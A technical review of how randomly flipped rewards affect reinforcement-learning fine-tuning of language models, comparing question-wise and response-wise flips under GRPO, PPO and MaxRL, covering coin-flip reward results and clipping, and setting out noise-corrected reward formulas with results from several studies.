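Take a group of 16 correct responses and flip each reward independently with probability 0.1. At least one reward flips with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 percent. If exactly one flips, the mean reward is 15/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, or about 0.24. The flipped response gets an advantage of

(0 − 15/16)/(√15/16) = −√15 ≈ −3.87,

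and the other 15 get about +0.26. Training then strongly discourages one correct response and slightly encourages 15 others that are just as good. Some programs, including the one Plesner and colleagues used, divide by the sample standard deviation instead, which gives −3.75 and +0.25.

Standard GRPO gives the lone response such a large advantage because it weights rare outcomes most heavily. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) expresses the advantage of a correct response as the square root of the number of wrong responses divided by the number of correct ones. A lone failure among 16 responses has an advantage equal in size to that of a lone success, but with the opposite sign.

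By symmetry, the average update from an all-correct group is still zero, but flipping adds variance. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group with unequal rewards the same total squared advantage, which is 16 for a group of 16. Since 81 percent of all-correct groups end up with unequal rewards, their squared advantages total about 13 per group on average. This is nearly as much as a group with both correct and wrong responses contributes under clean rewards, but these advantages contain no information about correctness.

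*Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) gives a general formula. With G responses, an all-correct group ends up with unequal rewards with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ.

The last term covers the case where every reward flips, which leaves the group unanimous again. For eight responses, the probability of ending up with mixed rewards is 15 percent at p = 0.02, 34 percent at p = 0.05 and 57 percent at p = 0.1. The same formula applies to all-wrong groups.

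Unanimous groups are common. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B to each of about 25,000 mathematics questions. About 65 percent of the groups were unanimous under three of the four checkers Xin tried. If we treat these verdicts as clean, response-wise flips at p = 0.1 would give 57 percent of the unanimous groups, or 37 percent of all groups, a nonzero update that is pure noise. Only 35 percent of all groups had both correct and wrong responses before the flips, so about half of the nonzero updates would come from noise alone. Question-wise flips would leave the unanimous groups unanimous, so those groups would still produce no update.

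Some algorithms save computation by dropping unanimous groups, in which all responses have the same reward. One is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Gupta and Joshi describe. It would not drop a unanimous group after a response-wise flip, because the group's rewards would then differ.

### How the amount of noise depends on the solve rate

The noise in both patterns has a simple formula when advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. Noise here is the variance of each response's advantage over the random flips, summed over the group, and c is the fraction of correct responses in the group. Question-wise flips give 4p(1 − p) · G · c(1 − c), which follows from the covariance above. Response-wise flips give p(1 − p)(G − 1), regardless of c. The table shows both for 16 responses at p = 0.1. "Signal" is the sum of the squared expected advantages, which is the same for both patterns.

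| Correct responses | Signal | Noise, question-wise | Noise, response-wise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 1.92 | 1.08 | 1.35 |
| 8 | 2.56 | 1.44 | 1.35 |

When half the responses in a group are correct, response-wise and question-wise flips add about the same amount of noise. As the responses become mostly correct or mostly wrong, question-wise noise shrinks in proportion to the signal, while response-wise noise stays the same. Response-wise flips should therefore be most harmful relative to question-wise flips on very hard questions and late in training, when the model solves most questions every time.

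Standard GRPO makes one-sided groups even more vulnerable to a flipped reward. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds up how far one false positive moves all the normalized advantages in a group of eight. The total is about 5.3 if the false positive is the only rewarded response, in which case all eight responses are wrong and the correct update is zero. If it is one of four rewarded responses, the paper's formula gives about 3.5, although the paper reports 3.32.

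### Four ways to flip unit tests

In programming problems, a flip can also affect part of a response's reward. For each question, Plesner and colleagues arrange the test results in a grid with one row for each of the 16 responses and one column for each of the three unit tests. They flip the entries in four patterns:

- **Single test:** each entry flips independently.
- **Whole response:** all three results for a response flip together, independently of the other responses.
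- **One test across the group:** all 16 results for a test flip together, independently of the other tests.
- **Whole group:** the entire grid flips together. This is the question-wise flipping of their main experiments.

Single-test flips change each reward less than whole-response flips do. If a program passes all three tests, one flipped result lowers its reward from 1 to 0.67, and the added variance is a third as large at the same p. However, 16 correct responses have 48 test results, so at p = 0.1 more than 99 percent of all-correct groups contain at least one flip. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these small differences as large as real ones. Single-test flips should therefore do less harm in groups with large real differences, but they disturb unanimous groups more often.

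Flipping one test across the group leaves every advantage at zero in an all-correct group, because all the rewards fall by the same amount. It can also be milder than flipping the whole group. Suppose each program either passes all three tests or fails all three. If one test flips, correct programs score 0.67 and wrong ones 0.33, and dividing by the standard deviation restores the clean advantages exactly. Wrong programs outscore correct ones only if at least two tests flip. At p = 0.1, this happens 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for whole-group flips.

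Flipping the result of one test for the whole group can create a false difference between programs that have equal scores but pass different tests. With three tests, a program that passes only tests 1 and 2 has a reward of 0.67, as does one that passes only tests 2 and 3. After a flip of test 1, the first has 0.33 and the second has 1. Programs that pass exactly the same tests still receive equal rewards.

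### Results at a flip rate of 0.1

Plesner and colleagues compared all four patterns on the MBPP problems at p = 0.1. "Best" is each run's highest validation reward from the clean checker, averaged over runs, and "final" is the average reward at the last evaluation.

| Flips | Qwen3 8B: runs | Best | Final | GLM4 9B: runs | Best | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 | 3 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
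| Whole group | 6 | 0.891 | 0.883 | 3 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| One test across the group | 2 | 0.893 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.891 | 0.869 |
| Whole response | 2 | 0.864 | 0.863 | 1 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| Single test | 2 | 0.854 | 0.852 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.864 |

For both models, flips that affected the whole group lowered the best reward by at most 1.4 points, while flips that varied between responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. So flipping 10 percent of single responses lowered Qwen3 8B's best reward more than flipping 30 percent of whole questions, which lowered it by about 2 points in the main sweep.

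Plesner and colleagues are uncertain about the size and reliability of these differences because most settings have only one or two runs. Pooling the Qwen3 runs gives somewhat firmer evidence. The average best reward differs by about 3 points between the eight runs with group-wide flips and the four runs with flips that varied between responses. If runs vary equally in all patterns, this is about four times the standard error. At the final evaluation, the difference is 2.5 points, or about two and a half times the standard error. The GLM4 runs differ in the same direction.

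The data are not enough to rank the patterns more finely. Single-test flips did more harm than whole-response flips to Qwen3, but less to GLM4. Flipping one test across the group was not clearly milder than flipping the whole group, although it should be according to the majority argument. Whole-group flips already caused so little loss that an even smaller loss would be hard to detect.

### Whether response-wise flips barely matter

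Lv and colleagues expected response-wise flips to slow convergence but hardly change final performance. Their argument covers only correct responses that lose a reward. At the 5 percent solve rate where their model started, 95 percent of the flips would instead give a reward to wrong responses.

Their view may still be right for PPO, the algorithm they used. PPO's baseline comes from a critic, so if all four responses to a question are wrong and their rewards are flipped together, all four can get positive advantages. Question-wise flipping therefore loses the benefit it has under GRPO, where all four advantages would be zero.

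In an idealized PPO update with a fixed critic, question-wise flips are slightly noisier than response-wise flips. A flip shifts a response's reward from its expected value by (Z − p)(1 − 2r), where Z now records whether that response's reward flips. Each response contributes the same variance to the update in both patterns. With question-wise flips, however, all responses to a question share the same Z, so each pair also adds a covariance of 4p(1 − p) times the squared length of the question's clean gradient. This covariance is small when the variation among single-response gradients is large compared with their average. The two patterns should then have similar effects under PPO. Lv and colleagues found little damage on MATH-500 from question-wise flips with p up to 0.4, so response-wise flips would probably have done little damage there too.

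The evidence under GRPO is mixed. Shen and colleagues found that standard GRPO with groups of eight learned slowly on competition mathematics problems at p = 0.1 and made no meaningful progress within 100 steps at p = 0.2. But Hou's response-wise runs on grade-school problems kept most of the gain achieved with clean rewards at p = 0.3, so learning does not generally stop at 0.2. Shen and colleagues compared standard GRPO with their own modified version under the same noise, not with question-wise flips, so their result does not show how much it matters whether flips apply to single responses or whole questions.

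The Plesner runs don't establish whether response-wise flips only delay learning, as Lv and colleagues expected. For Qwen3 8B, the runs with flips that varied between responses reached their best rewards at steps 249 and 229 on average, close to the final evaluation at step 259, so they may still have been improving. The GLM4 run with whole-response flips peaked at 0.866 at step 59 and ended at 0.835, which looks less like a delay. But the clean GLM4 runs also declined, from 0.905 to 0.884, so this one run isn't enough to rule out a delay.

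A decisive experiment would train the same model with question-wise and response-wise flips at several rates, using both PPO and GRPO, with at least five runs per setting and enough steps for accuracy to level off. If unanimous groups cause the difference between the two kinds of flips, that difference should be largest for standard GRPO and smaller for GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Before each update, experimenters could also remove every group whose clean verdicts are unanimous. If response-wise flips then did no more harm than question-wise flips, the noise from those groups would explain the difference.

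### Separate draws for false positives and false negatives

Plesner and colleagues also varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, with group-wide errors. For each question they made two independent draws. With probability FN, the first draw turned every passed test into a failure. With probability FP, the second turned every failed test into a pass. There are three possible effects on a group in which every response contains code:

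- If neither draw produces an error, the advantages are unchanged. The probability is (1 − FN)(1 − FP).
- If both do, every result flips and the advantages reverse. The probability is FN · FP.
- If only one does, all responses get the same reward, either all 0 or all 1, and the advantages vanish. The probability is FN + FP − 2 · FN · FP.

With FN = 0.3 and FP = 0.1, for example, the signal A stays intact 63 percent of the time, reverses 3 percent of the time and disappears 34 percent of the time. The mean of the noisy signal is 0.63A − 0.03A = 0.6A. In general, the mean is (1 − FN − FP)A, or J·A, and the covariance is [FN(1 − FN) + FP(1 − FP)]AAᵀ.

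When both rates equal p, the mean is the same as with a single question-wise draw, but the covariance is half as large. At p = 0.1, two draws leave 81 percent of groups intact, reverse 1 percent and leave 18 percent with no training signal, while a single draw leaves 90 percent intact and reverses 10 percent. Both methods have the same error rates and the same J, so error rates and J do not fully determine the training signal, even when every error affects the whole group.

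Swapping the two error rates leaves all three probabilities unchanged, so a run with 50 percent false negatives and 15 percent false positives has the same distribution of advantages as one with 15 percent false negatives and 50 percent false positives. The design therefore cannot show which error does more harm, however many runs it includes. The penalty for missing code barely changes this. When only one draw produces an error, a group with some missing code still teaches the model to include code, but this effect differs by only about 0.001 percent between the two cases.

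Plesner and colleagues tested a grid of 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, almost all with a single run. The grid includes ten pairs of settings with the two rates swapped. The best rewards within a pair differed by 1.3 points on average and by up to 2.6. The setting with more false negatives scored higher in six pairs, lower in three and the same in one. Swapping the rates does not change the distribution of advantages, so these differences mostly reflect chance variation between runs, rather than false positives being worse.

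Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues as advising practitioners to prioritize precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct. The September revision no longer draws that conclusion from the grid. Drawing flips separately for each response, as Rad and colleagues did, can distinguish false negatives from false positives. If one response in eight is correct, for example, only that response can become a false negative, while any of the other seven can become a false positive.

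## Why measured breakdown points differ from one half

The factor 1 − 2p reaches zero at p = 0.5, so in theory every setup should stop learning at exactly that noise level. Measured breakdown points are often lower, and one model still made most of its clean gain at 0.5. Two experiments in the table below have unusual setups. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewarded each response at random with probability 0.5. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* (Budianu and Bejar, 2026), a Stanford student project, used an algorithm that gives rare successes extra weight. Percentages in the table are shares of the clean gain.

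| Study | Model and task | Algorithm and flips | Held up at | Broke down at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | PPO, question-wise | 0.4: 95% | 0.5: training failed |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | PPO, question-wise | | 0.3: accuracy of 0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, short Python programs | GRPO, question-wise | 0.3: 95%; 0.4: 79% | 0.5: ended below its starting score |
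| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python programs | GRPO, response-wise, unequal rates | J = 0.7 (as at p = 0.15): 73% | J = 0.3 (as at p = 0.35): 23 to 40% |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, grade-school mathematics | GRPO, response-wise | 0.3: −1.4 points (fitted) | 0.4: −17.8 points (fitted) |
| Hou | One-billion-parameter model, grade-school mathematics | GRPO, response-wise | 0.3: 61 and 83% | Not reached |
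| Shen and colleagues | Competition mathematics | GRPO, response-wise | 0.1: slow learning | 0.2: no progress in 100 steps |
| Budianu and Bejar | Qwen2.5-0.5B, arithmetic puzzles | Maximum-likelihood RL, response-wise | | 0.1: 29.8% correct, against 51.3% clean |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | GRPO, coin-flip rewards | 0.5: 74% | Not reached |

Each experiment tested only a few flip rates, so its breakdown point is known only to lie between two tested rates. The rows also differ in several respects at once, so the spread in breakdown points cannot be attributed to any one column.

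The measured breakdown point also depends on the metric. In the runs of Plesner and colleagues, the best single-program accuracy was 75.6 percent at p = 0.4, against 81.4 percent with clean rewards. With 16 attempts per problem, both sets of runs solved 89.4 percent of problems.

### A limited budget

At p = 0.4, a run needs between 5 and 25 times as much data as a clean run, depending on how much the randomness of the updates matters. The same relation can be solved for the flip rate. Suppose a run can afford B times the data that a clean run needs to reach some accuracy. The highest flip rate at which it can still get there is

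p = ½(1 − 1/B)

if only the average update matters, and

p = ½(1 − 1/√B)

if training has to average out the noise as well. With twice the data, these limits are 0.25 and 0.15. With ten times the data, they are 0.45 and 0.34. Tolerating p = 0.49 would take between 50 and 2,500 times the data, so an experiment with an ordinary budget should break down somewhere below one half even if the theory is exactly right.

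The number of steps is not the only factor. Hou's runs were shorter than those of Shen and colleagues but tolerated a higher flip rate, probably because Hou used easier questions.

### Questions the model rarely solves

Hard questions supply little signal to begin with, and response-wise flips add the same amount of noise to them as to any other question. The size of this handicap is easy to work out when the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. Let a be the solve rate and G the group size. The squares of the expected advantages in a group add up to (1 − 2p)² · a(1 − a) · (G − 1) on average, and the flips add a variance of p(1 − p) · (G − 1). The ratio of signal to flip noise is therefore

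(1 − 2p)² · a(1 − a) / (p(1 − p)).

At p = 0.1, this ratio is 1.78 for a question the model solves 50 percent of the time, 0.64 for one it solves 10 percent of the time, and 0.07 for one it solves 1 percent of the time. For the 50 percent question, the ratio falls to 0.07 only when p reaches about 0.37. By this measure, a flip rate of 0.1 on very hard questions is as harmful as a flip rate of about 0.37 on questions of medium difficulty.

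When every response to a question is wrong, flipping all of their rewards has no effect under GRPO, because the rewards are still equal, but it adds noise under PPO. Lv and colleagues used PPO, so a model with a low solve rate would have had a low signal-to-noise ratio in their experiments.

That could explain why Llama-3.1-8B learned slowly there, but it would not be enough to explain a drop to 0 at p = 0.3. Noisy updates may also damage some models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on coin-flip rewards in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, and the model's accuracy on MATH-500 eventually declined. But noise does not always do this, since Rad and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B runs at J = 0 stayed close to their starting accuracy for 1,410 steps.

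A low solve rate is also an unreliable warning sign. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model, on newly generated arithmetic problems. Two checkpoints that started at 3.5 percent reached 8.5 and 55 percent in their best runs with clean rewards. The amount of signal a model supplies at the start is evidently a poor predictor of how much it can learn from that signal, so a sweep of flip rates needs a clean run of the same model for comparison.

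### Giving rare successes more weight

Ordinary policy gradients raise the solve rate a. Maximum-likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL) raises its logarithm instead. The gradient of log a is the gradient of a divided by a, so a question solved 1 percent of the time gets 100 times the weight it would have under the ordinary objective. In practice, the algorithm divides each centered reward by the group's mean reward:

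Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (mean of the group's rewards)

If K of N responses earn the reward, each of them has an advantage of (N − K)/K and each of the others has −1. A single success among 16 responses therefore gets an advantage of 15, compared with 3.87 under GRPO and 0.94 without any division. If all 16 responses are wrong and one is rewarded by mistake, that response also gets an advantage of 15.

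Flipping also removes most of the extra weight that real successes on hard questions would have had. The algorithm divides by the observed mean, which in a large group is μ = p + (1 − 2p)a, rather than by a. The expected gradient is therefore multiplied by

(1 − 2p) · a/μ.

At p = 0.1 and a solve rate of 10 percent, this factor is 0.44, compared with 0.62 for GRPO. At a solve rate of 1 percent, it is 0.07, compared with 0.26. The gradient's direction is still right for any p below one half, but on hard questions the gradient becomes very small and false positives add large random updates.

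Budianu and Bejar tested MaxRL on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 50 steps with 16 responses per question and flipped each reward independently with probability p. At p = 0.1, accuracy on a single attempt fell from 51.3 to 29.8 percent. The chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts fell much less, from 78.0 to 74.0 percent, so the model could still find solutions but produced them less reliably.

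In a replay of recorded responses, false positives would have received 4.5 percent of the weight in a MaxRL update at p = 0.01 and 30.8 percent at p = 0.1. Giving less weight to groups with few successes early in training raised single-answer accuracy at p = 0.1 from 29.8 to 41.9 percent, which is consistent with these groups causing much of the damage.

RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward and does not divide the result by anything. On a toy problem with 48 questions and 12 possible answers per question, raising p from 0 to 0.2 lowered accuracy from 66.5 to 25.3 percent with MaxRL and from 89.1 to 69.6 percent with RLOO.

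This is minor evidence, because each setting in the language-model experiment had a single run, and single-answer accuracy varied considerably between runs at higher noise levels. Memory limits also forced Budianu and Bejar to compute each gradient from eight of the 16 responses, reserving up to six places for responses marked as successes. In a group of wrong responses with one false positive, the false positive was always kept, while more than half of the others were dropped. This probably made the noise worse than MaxRL alone would have.

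### A reward that nobody flipped

A run can also keep learning at p = 0.5 if part of the reward is never flipped. Plesner and colleagues, for example, left the −0.25 penalty for missing code unflipped at every flip rate.

With clean rewards, a program that fails every test earns 0, which is 0.25 more than a response without code. After flipping, the failing program earns p on average, so the gap grows to p + 0.25. At p = 0.5 the gap is 0.75, three times as large as with clean rewards. Correct and failing programs then earn the same average reward, but both still earn more than a response without code. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this preference for writing code. Plesner and colleagues show that responses with code have a higher average advantage than those without in every mixed group, whether or not the flip occurs.

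This could matter a lot for their model, which early in training often ran out of tokens before answering. Untrained Qwen3 8B had an average validation reward of 0.487. The four runs at p = 0.5 peaked an average of 11 points above that, then fell well below it. That gain is uncertain because it is only about twice the standard error and comes from picking each run's highest score.

Even if the temporary gain is real, it does not contradict the factor 1 − 2p, because that factor applies only to the part of the reward that experimenters flip. They could test the factor properly at p = 0.5 by dropping the format penalty, or by measuring correctness only among responses that contain a complete program.

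### The extra term from clipping

Clipping changes the objective at every flip rate, and its effect has an exact form for question-wise flips. Take one token whose response has the clean advantage A. Let ρ be the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling, and let L and U be the lower and upper limits on that ratio. The clipped objective ℓ is the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ held between the limits. For the two possible signs this gives

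ℓ(ρ, |A|) = |A| · min(ρ, U)

ℓ(ρ, −|A|) = −|A| · max(ρ, L).

Between the limits, both lines reduce to the ratio times the advantage, so they cancel when added. Above U they add up to |A|(U − ρ), and below L to |A|(ρ − L). If D is the distance by which ρ lies outside the limits, and zero when it lies inside, then in all cases

ℓ(ρ, A) + ℓ(ρ, −A) = −|A|D.

A question-wise flip replaces A with −A with probability p. The expected objective is therefore

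(1 − p) · ℓ(ρ, A) + p · ℓ(ρ, −A) = (1 − 2p) · ℓ(ρ, A) − p|A|D.

With clipping, the expected objective at flip rate p has two terms. The first is the clean objective multiplied by 1 − 2p. The second, which Plesner and colleagues derived, penalizes tokens whose probability has changed by more than the clipping limits allow. Its weight relative to the first term is p/(1 − 2p), which is 0.125 at p = 0.1, 0.75 at p = 0.3 and 2 at p = 0.4. So as the flip rate rises, clipping does less to shape learning and more to keep the model close to the version that sampled the responses.

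At p = 0.5, the average objective reduces to −|A|D/2, where D is the ratio's distance outside the clipping limit. For a token with A = 1, a ratio of 1.4 and an upper limit of 1.28, the objective is 1.28 without a flip and −1.4 with one. The average is −0.06, which is minus half the distance of 0.12, and it rises as the ratio moves back toward the limit.

The penalty can have an effect only when a program makes several updates from one batch, and Shao and colleagues made eight. The derivation also treats the ratio as independent of whether the response's own reward was flipped. That is reasonable if the program uses each response for a single update, but not if it reuses a response after an earlier update has moved that response's probability in the direction of the flipped reward.

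Limiting how much the model changes during training may protect it from noise. El Mansouri and colleagues trained without clipping the probability ratios, and Gupta and Joshi point out that restoring clipping in a short test raised the score of the run with uncorrected noise by about 6 points.

### Coin-flip rewards

Flipping a reward with p = 0.5 makes it equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever its original value. Shao and colleagues assigned each response a random reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, without using a checker, which is equivalent to response-wise flipping at one half. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialized for mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps and no KL penalty. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4 percent, compared with a gain of 29.1 points with true rewards.

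Runs that rewarded each response at random with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, rather than 0.5, also improved by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. With probability 0, nothing changed, as expected when all rewards are equal. J is zero in all of these cases.

Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse under the same treatment. Not all Qwen models benefit either. Lv and colleagues' PPO run on Qwen-2.5-7B failed at p = 0.5, and Qwen2.5-3B barely improved at J = 0 in Rad and colleagues' code experiments.

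Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. The upper limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, so a token at 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024, while a token at 0.85 can never reach its limit of 1.02. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does most. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes writing Python code in its reasoning without running it. Before training, 65 percent of its responses contained such code, and 60.9 percent of those were correct, compared with 28.0 percent of the rest. Coin-flip training raised the share with code to as much as 95.6 percent. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this increase alone would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the observed gain.

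Wu and colleagues think Qwen2.5-Math-7B has memorized problems from the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it completed the remaining text exactly in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also hypothesizes that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that the model's strength matters, because a strong model produces few wrong responses and so gives random rewards fewer chances to reinforce them. The paper reports gains in Llama and QwQ models as well. It also calculates that the bias from clipping is too weak to produce learning by itself, although it makes the model's output more predictable.

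None of these accounts explains the results of Mao and colleagues. Random rewards improved some OLMo-2 checkpoints on freshly generated problems, which the model cannot have memorized. In another experiment, they trained two checkpoints on identical recorded responses with identical random rewards, so that neither could benefit from producing better responses. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 2.9. When they came from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points and the earlier one gained 0.6. The checkpoint being trained must therefore matter, though gains varied widely between runs. In the setting with an average gain of 4.5 points, the best run went from 13.5 to 80 percent.

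This spread is a reason to be careful with single runs. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with four algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true policy gradient closely, but changed considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. They also tested GRPO on a choice between two equally good options, and it drifted toward whichever option was more likely at the start, which the plain policy gradient did not do.

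This supports clipping or normalization as part of the explanation, since RLOO uses neither. It fits less well with memorization or model strength as complete explanations, because all four algorithms used the same model and test. But Shao and colleagues found that some runs still improved by chance after they removed clipping, so clipping is probably not the only cause.

### What a flip test on such a model can show

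Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a range of flip rates can show whether a training setup still raises a benchmark score when many rewards are wrong. A further comparison is needed to show that the increase came from the information about correctness that remained in the rewards after the flips.

A hypothetical run at p = 0.4 that gained 25 points on MATH-500 would keep 86 percent of the 29.1 points gained with true rewards. But coin-flip rewards alone gained 21.4 points. Subtracting that from both gains leaves 3.6 points for the noisy run and 7.7 for true rewards, so the noisy run would keep only 47 percent. This correction is rough, because if true rewards and coin flips both train the model to use more code, their gains overlap and the subtraction understates the effect of true rewards.

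The run at p = 0.5 is therefore an essential control. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such uninformative rewards as a standard check. In the experiments of Lv and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B failed at p = 0.5, which suggests that the model needed some information about correctness and makes their result at p = 0.4 more convincing. But PPO results can depend on the random seed, so one failed run is a weak control, and several would be much better.

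Testing on new problems also helps. Shao and colleagues tested models on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data cutoff. True rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other reward types changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Flip rates above one half are a sharper test, because a useful habit and the expected gradient then pull accuracy in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues tested rates up to p = 1 with the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, coin-flip rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and fully inverted rewards quickly reduced accuracy. On problems it could not have seen before, even Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy changed in the direction given by the sign of 1 − 2p.

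## Correcting the reward when the flip rate is known

An experimenter who knows the flip rate can remove the bias from each reward before training uses it. Flipping turns a clean reward r into p + (1 − 2p)r on average, so subtracting p and dividing by 1 − 2p recovers r:

r̂ = (r̃ − p)/(1 − 2p)

Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction. At p = 0.2, an observed reward of 1 becomes 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, and an observed reward of 0 becomes −0.2/0.6, or about −0.33. A correct response gets 1.33 with probability 0.8 and −0.33 with probability 0.2, which averages to 1. A wrong response gets the same two values with the probabilities swapped, which averages to 0.

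With unequal error rates, the formula becomes r̂ = (r̃ − FP)/J, which comes from Natarajan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues extended it to more than two reward values and call the corrected value a "surrogate reward". For continuous rewards, they sort the values into bins. Finer bins lose less detail but require estimating more error rates.

### Symmetric flips: a change of scale

Subtracting the group mean from the corrected rewards gives

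r̂ᵢ − mean of the group's r̂ = (r̃ᵢ − mean of the group's r̃)/(1 − 2p).

The baseline cancels the subtracted p, so the correction only makes every advantage larger by the same factor. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as raising the learning rate by that factor, which doesn't require knowing p.

| Flip rate p | Observed 1 becomes | Observed 0 becomes | Factor on advantages | Standard deviation from the flips |
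| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 2.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 5 | 2.45 |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 10 | 4.97 |

After correction, the average difference between a correct and a wrong response is 1 at every flip rate. The last column shows the drawback, which is that the random part of each reward grows by the same factor as the signal. Their ratio doesn't change, so averaging out the noise still takes about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as much data. The correction can speed up a run whose steps were too small on average, but it adds no information about which responses were correct.

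Standard GRPO removes even the change of scale, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose the observed rewards in a group are 1, 0, 0, 0. At p = 0.2, the corrected rewards are 1.33, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33, and their standard deviation is 1.67 times as large. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for the others, with or without the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that this happens with any linear correction.

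Adam has a similar effect, since it divides out a constant factor on all gradients. The correction still changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, because it scales up only the reward term. Under Adam, a corrected run with KL coefficient β should behave much like an uncorrected run with the smaller coefficient (1 − 2p)β. Without a KL penalty, the two runs should be nearly the same.

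### What a correction can still change

Unequal error rates do not alter this picture by themselves. Centering removes FP, and the correction again multiplies all advantages by one number, 1/J.

Above a flip rate of one half, though, the correction is essential because it reverses the order of the observed rewards. At p = 0.7, an observed 1 becomes −0.75 and an observed 0 becomes 1.75, so training again favors correct responses. GRPO's normalization doesn't undo this, because it cancels the size of the correction factor but not its sign.

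Correcting the reward can also help when the flip rate varies between questions. If half the questions have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.4, flips shrink the gradients to 0.8 of their clean size on the first half and 0.2 on the second. Correcting each question's reward with its own flip rate makes the weights equal again. But the flips then add about 43 times as much variance on the noisier questions, so a run with little data may do better with the unequal weights.

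The remaining use concerns the division by the standard deviation, which flips inflate most on very easy and very hard questions. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore correct the rewards first, center them, and then divide by an estimate of the clean standard deviation. For symmetric flips, their estimate of the clean variance is

Z = (variance of the group's r̃ − p(1 − p))/(1 − 2p)²,

and they divide the centered rewards by √Z. In a large group at p = 0.2, this multiplies the usual GRPO advantages by 1.67 for a question solved half the time and by about 2.4 for one solved 10 percent of the time.

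Small groups make Z unreliable. In a group of five with one rewarded response, the sample variance of the observed rewards is 0.2. At p = 0.2, √Z is 1/3 and the rewarded response gets an advantage of 4, compared with 1.79 without the correction. At p = 0.3, Z is negative because p(1 − p) is 0.21, which exceeds the sample variance. The algorithm then replaces Z with a small positive constant, and the advantage depends mostly on the constant chosen. A constant of 0.01 would give an advantage of 20. The only reward in a group like this is often a false positive.

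### Results with independent synthetic flips

El Mansouri and colleagues released *Noise-corrected GRPO* in October 2025 and presented it at ICML 2026. Most of their experiments use Dr. GRPO, which skips the division. They flipped each response's reward independently. The false-negative rate was 0.1 higher than the false-positive rate in every Dr. GRPO run and 0.1 lower in the one GRPO setting, so no setting was exactly symmetric. They trained with five responses per question for ten passes through the data. The table gives the Dr. GRPO runs' final accuracy on GSM8K, scored by a clean checker.

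| False-positive, false-negative rate | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 74.3% | | 65.7% | |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

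The largest uncorrected loss is 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.1. The smallest is 0.2 points, for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, the larger collection of competition problems from which MATH-500 is drawn. It scored 52.8 percent with clean rewards and 52.6 percent at J = 0.3. With the same error rates on the same problems, Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2 to 24.9 percent. Evidently, J alone is a poor predictor of the size of the loss, which also depends on the model.

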